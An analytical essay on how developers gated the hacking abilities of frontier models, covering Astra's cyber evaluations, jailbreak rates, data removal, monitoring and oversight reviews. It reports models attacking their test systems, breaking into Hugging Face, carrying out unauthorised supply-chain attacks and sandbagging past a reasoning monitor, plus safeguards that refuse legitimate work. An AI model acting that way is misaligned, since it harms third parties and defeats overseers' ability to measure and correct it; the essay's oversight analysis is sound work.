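One of OpenAI's tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The score depends on how far a model gets towards taking control of the program. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different one and used that.

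OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Longer trials most closely matched the wording of the Critical threshold. OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to break into a browser and an operating system. They gave it the source code and standard tools but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra produced a working browser attack after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

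An outside firm, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that use real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Since the Critical definition refers to hardened systems, the rating depends mainly on OpenAI's own trials. OpenAI could have used Irregular's results to argue for the lower rating, which would have saved it time and money.

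#### What the rating required

OpenAI had to guard against criminals using Astra and against Astra attacking someone without being instructed to. The company had already paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. It held back one large training run until 28 August while it set stricter security requirements. It also encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored all work in which Astra used tools, and required the model to pass behavioural tests before staff could use it.

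OpenAI relied on several layers of safeguards for the public release of Astra. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers check conversations and can block an answer, and OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that look dangerous. A separate monitor checks for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions.

These safeguards did well in testing but did not stop every jailbreak. On a set of difficult jailbreaks for hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got past the model itself, though the classifiers might have stopped some of them. Four private red-teaming firms tested the model with its safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. It expects that some jailbreaks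 will always exist and aims to make them hard to find.

OpenAI also kept the most sensitive functions for approved users. Under its Daybreak Blue programme, security workers get a version of Astra that refuses fewer requests. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit (a program that shows a flaw is real), compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. Because a Daybreak Blue account would be much more useful to an attacker, individual members must use stronger account security.

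OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended release, and the company's leadership concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. OpenAI keeps the full safeguards report internal because some of its details could help attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold a working jailbreak, but it does not explain why OpenAI published no acceptance criterion, such as how many hours a skilled attacker must need to find a reliable jailbreak. Without one, outsiders can see that OpenAI did a lot of work but cannot tell what results would have stopped the launch.

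#### The British test

OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the same rating. AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November on Zero Energy, its simulated hardened network, and published the results on 1 December. Constantin reports that AISI spent five months on the network, built it with the security firm SpecterOps and had the National Cyber Security Centre review the design.

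| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives 95% confidence that its true success rate under these conditions is above about 78% (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the conditions favoured the model. The model's cyber safeguards were off. No security team was defending the network, although a team would have had about 15 hours to notice the intruder in a typical run. An error in the set-up also gave the model extra access at the start, which a real attacker would first have to obtain.

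AISI therefore measured what someone could do with the model after getting past all of OpenAI's protections. The result supports the Critical rating but does not show that the release was a mistake. It makes the jailbreak tests more important, because anyone who found a reliable way around the safeguards could attack a network like this one for a few hundred dollars and afford to try many networks.

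### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing the lessons

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to reduce the model's hacking ability. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and released a model that was still far better at hacking than the previous one.

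The effect was probably small because much of hacking is ordinary technical work. A model that can read a large program, find the mistake in it and write code to test a theory has learned most of what it needs for hacking, even if nobody shows it an attack. Removing more of that knowledge would also make the model worse at programming, which many customers want it for.

Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November. It cannot withdraw copies that other people have downloaded, add a filter to them or ban a user who runs one at home. Someone with the right data and enough computing power can also train the missing material back in. China's pre-launch assessment does not test hacking ability, so it offers no protection against this.

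For a model with public weights, changing the training data still has one advantage over an external filter. A user can remove the filter immediately, but it takes work to teach the model what was left out of its training. Developers of such models should measure how much work that takes. Moonshot could have given a team of testers a copy of the model and a fixed budget for retraining, then run the hacking test again. A score of 81% before retraining is weak evidence of how the model would perform after an attacker had worked on it for a month.

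### Comparing the gates

The three developers tried to keep dangerous abilities from criminals in different ways:

| | Limited access | General release with safeguards | Changed training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Main protection | The choice of users | Refusals, classifiers, monitoring and account checks | Less hacking ability |
| Likely failure | A stolen account or a dishonest employee | A reliable jailbreak | Retraining |
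| Repair after release | Cut off the user | Block the jailbreak or ban the account | None for downloaded copies |
| Who loses out | Defenders without access | Security workers whose legitimate requests the model refuses | Anyone who wants the model for defensive work |

Limited access is the safest choice when a new model is much more capable than earlier models and nobody knows how well its safeguards work. It becomes harder to justify as other developers catch up, because criminals can then use another model while many defenders still cannot use this one. General release with safeguards reaches far more defenders, but it only works if the developer keeps testing the safeguards and repairs them quickly. OpenAI combined the two approaches for Astra by giving everyone access to ordinary functions and limiting advanced hacking functions to approved users.

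A developer that publishes weights gives up both of these protections. If its model is as dangerous as the ones that others restrict, removing some training material does not adequately replace them. The developer should either show that the dangerous ability is hard to restore or keep the weights private.

### When the company changes the rules

Companies often revise their own thresholds. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. In May 2025 it loosened its standard for protecting model weights from theft by no longer requiring defenses against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard.

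Axios reported on 18 August 2026, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached the thresholds. Redefining a danger just as a company's own product becomes dangerous invites suspicion, though OpenAI judged Astra by the 2025 definition and gave it the highest rating.

Companies can have good reasons to revise a framework. Hacking tests, like prompt injection tests, go out of date, and OpenAI has retired two hacking tests. Some of Anthropic's revisions made the company easier to hold to account. In April 2026, for example, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, the power to request external reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

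Companies could remain free to revise their thresholds and still prevent the worst abuse of that freedom by judging each model against the thresholds in force when its training began. A company that found its old threshold foolish could still say so, but it would have to release the model in open breach of that threshold or wait to apply a new one to its next model.

### Pressure from rivals

Competition can affect a release decision. OpenAI, for example, may adjust its safeguards if a careless rival releases a high-risk model. A 2025 news report, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, linked this exception to growing pressure on developers to release models quickly. If every company had such an exception, one reckless release could lead them all to loosen their safeguards.

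The argument for the exception is that strict safeguards achieve less when an attacker can use another company's model. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, so a criminal has less reason to spend weeks looking for a jailbreak in Astra. But OpenAI should loosen its safeguards only for abilities that the rival's model already has, because they still prevent harm if Astra can break into networks that Kimi cannot.

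Competition does not always make companies less careful. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a rival to Mythos Preview, and also limited it to vetted experts. OpenAI later delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. These examples show that a leading company can be somewhat cautious, but they are less reassuring about a company that is behind and needs customers.

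### Models in use before release

Checks at public release do not control what a company does with a model beforehand. The Brennan Center made this objection in October 2026, a few months after models being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. A new model that staff use to write code and run experiments may have more access and fewer safeguards than any version released to customers.

OpenAI's framework addresses part of this objection by requiring safeguards during development for models rated Critical. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face attack, was rated only High, so the rule would not have required those safeguards for it. A better trigger would be any test or task in which a model can act on its own with reduced safeguards, whatever its rating.

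OpenAI has since gone further than its framework by publishing, on 18 November, separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives two examples. OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops training if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

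These measures address what went wrong in the summer. However, the 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automated system gives the order, and OpenAI had failed to act on a warning sign in May. A fast switch is useful only if the monitor works and people understand its alerts.

### What outsiders found

The monitors may become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without revealing this in its written reasoning. A monitor that read the reasoning caught the deception less than 11% of the time, compared with almost 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Deliberate underperformance cannot have lowered Astra's hacking rating, which was already the highest. But if a later model gets a low score, OpenAI will have more trouble proving that the model didn't do badly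 on purpose.

Outside testers can also reach a different conclusion from the developer. In OpenAI's tests, Astra behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. When given nearly impossible hacking exercises, Sol attacked the surrounding test system in about 55% of cases, and Astra never did. On 28 September, 25 days after release, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be true because a model can behave well in one situation and badly in another, which is why a developer should not be the only one to choose the test situations.

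The most detailed outside review is the evaluation group METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026. It covers the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, not the risk that criminals use a model for hacking. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

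METR nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

METR's review of Anthropic's claim is good evidence for giving outside reviewers confidential material, but it also shows the limits of a review. METR could publicly disagree with Anthropic's reasoning but could not delay a model, and it published its findings about three months after the date Anthropic's claim covered. If a company's models are safe mainly because their abilities are low, the next model may need a new safety argument, and the review should finish before that model is in wide use.

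### What a system card leaves to deployers

A system card gives a deployer much better information than a general promise that a model is safe. Astra's card reports success rates for prompt injection, describes outside tests and lists known weaknesses. But most of its hacking tests measure what the model could do to other people's systems. The software firm that builds the bank's assistant needs to know how well the model resists attack and which of OpenAI's protections will apply to its product.

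The second point depends on a technical choice that the bank may never hear about. OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions works differently with each programming interface:

| How the firm connects to Astra | What the monitor can do |
|---|---|
| Chat Completions | Nothing, because OpenAI does not use it there |
| Responses, with each request sent separately | Check the request and send an alert |
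| Responses, with a continuing session | Check the whole session, send an alert and stop the session |

Suppose a hidden instruction in an email leads the assistant to try to send a customer's records to a stranger. The monitor might stop this in a continuing session, but with separate requests the firm might get an alert only after the records have gone. Even in a continuing session, the monitor runs alongside the assistant's work and does not approve each action in advance, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. The bank should ask which interface the firm uses and who receives alerts outside working hours.

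Safeguards can also cause problems. OpenAI warns that its checks may stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. A task run through the programming interface cannot resume once the monitor stops it. If the assistant moves money out of a customer's savings to pay a bill and the monitor then ends the session, the bill stays unpaid and the money is in the wrong account. The bank cannot learn from a system card whether its payment software handles this correctly, so it has to interrupt the assistant at each step of a payment in a test system and check what state the payment is left in.

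Testing should also include harmless requests that look suspicious. A customer who pastes in a fraudulent email and asks whether it is genuine needs an answer, but the model might refuse because the text looks like an attack.

Some deployers already run their own trials. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government case study, describes how the Government Cyber Coordination Centre is exploring safe uses of frontier models in defending government systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, hosting companies, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. That division is sensible if each party can find out what it needs to know. A bank can control its assistant's permissions, but it cannot test protections that OpenAI applies out of sight. If its supplier has chosen an interface without those protections, the bank cannot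 learn this from a system card.
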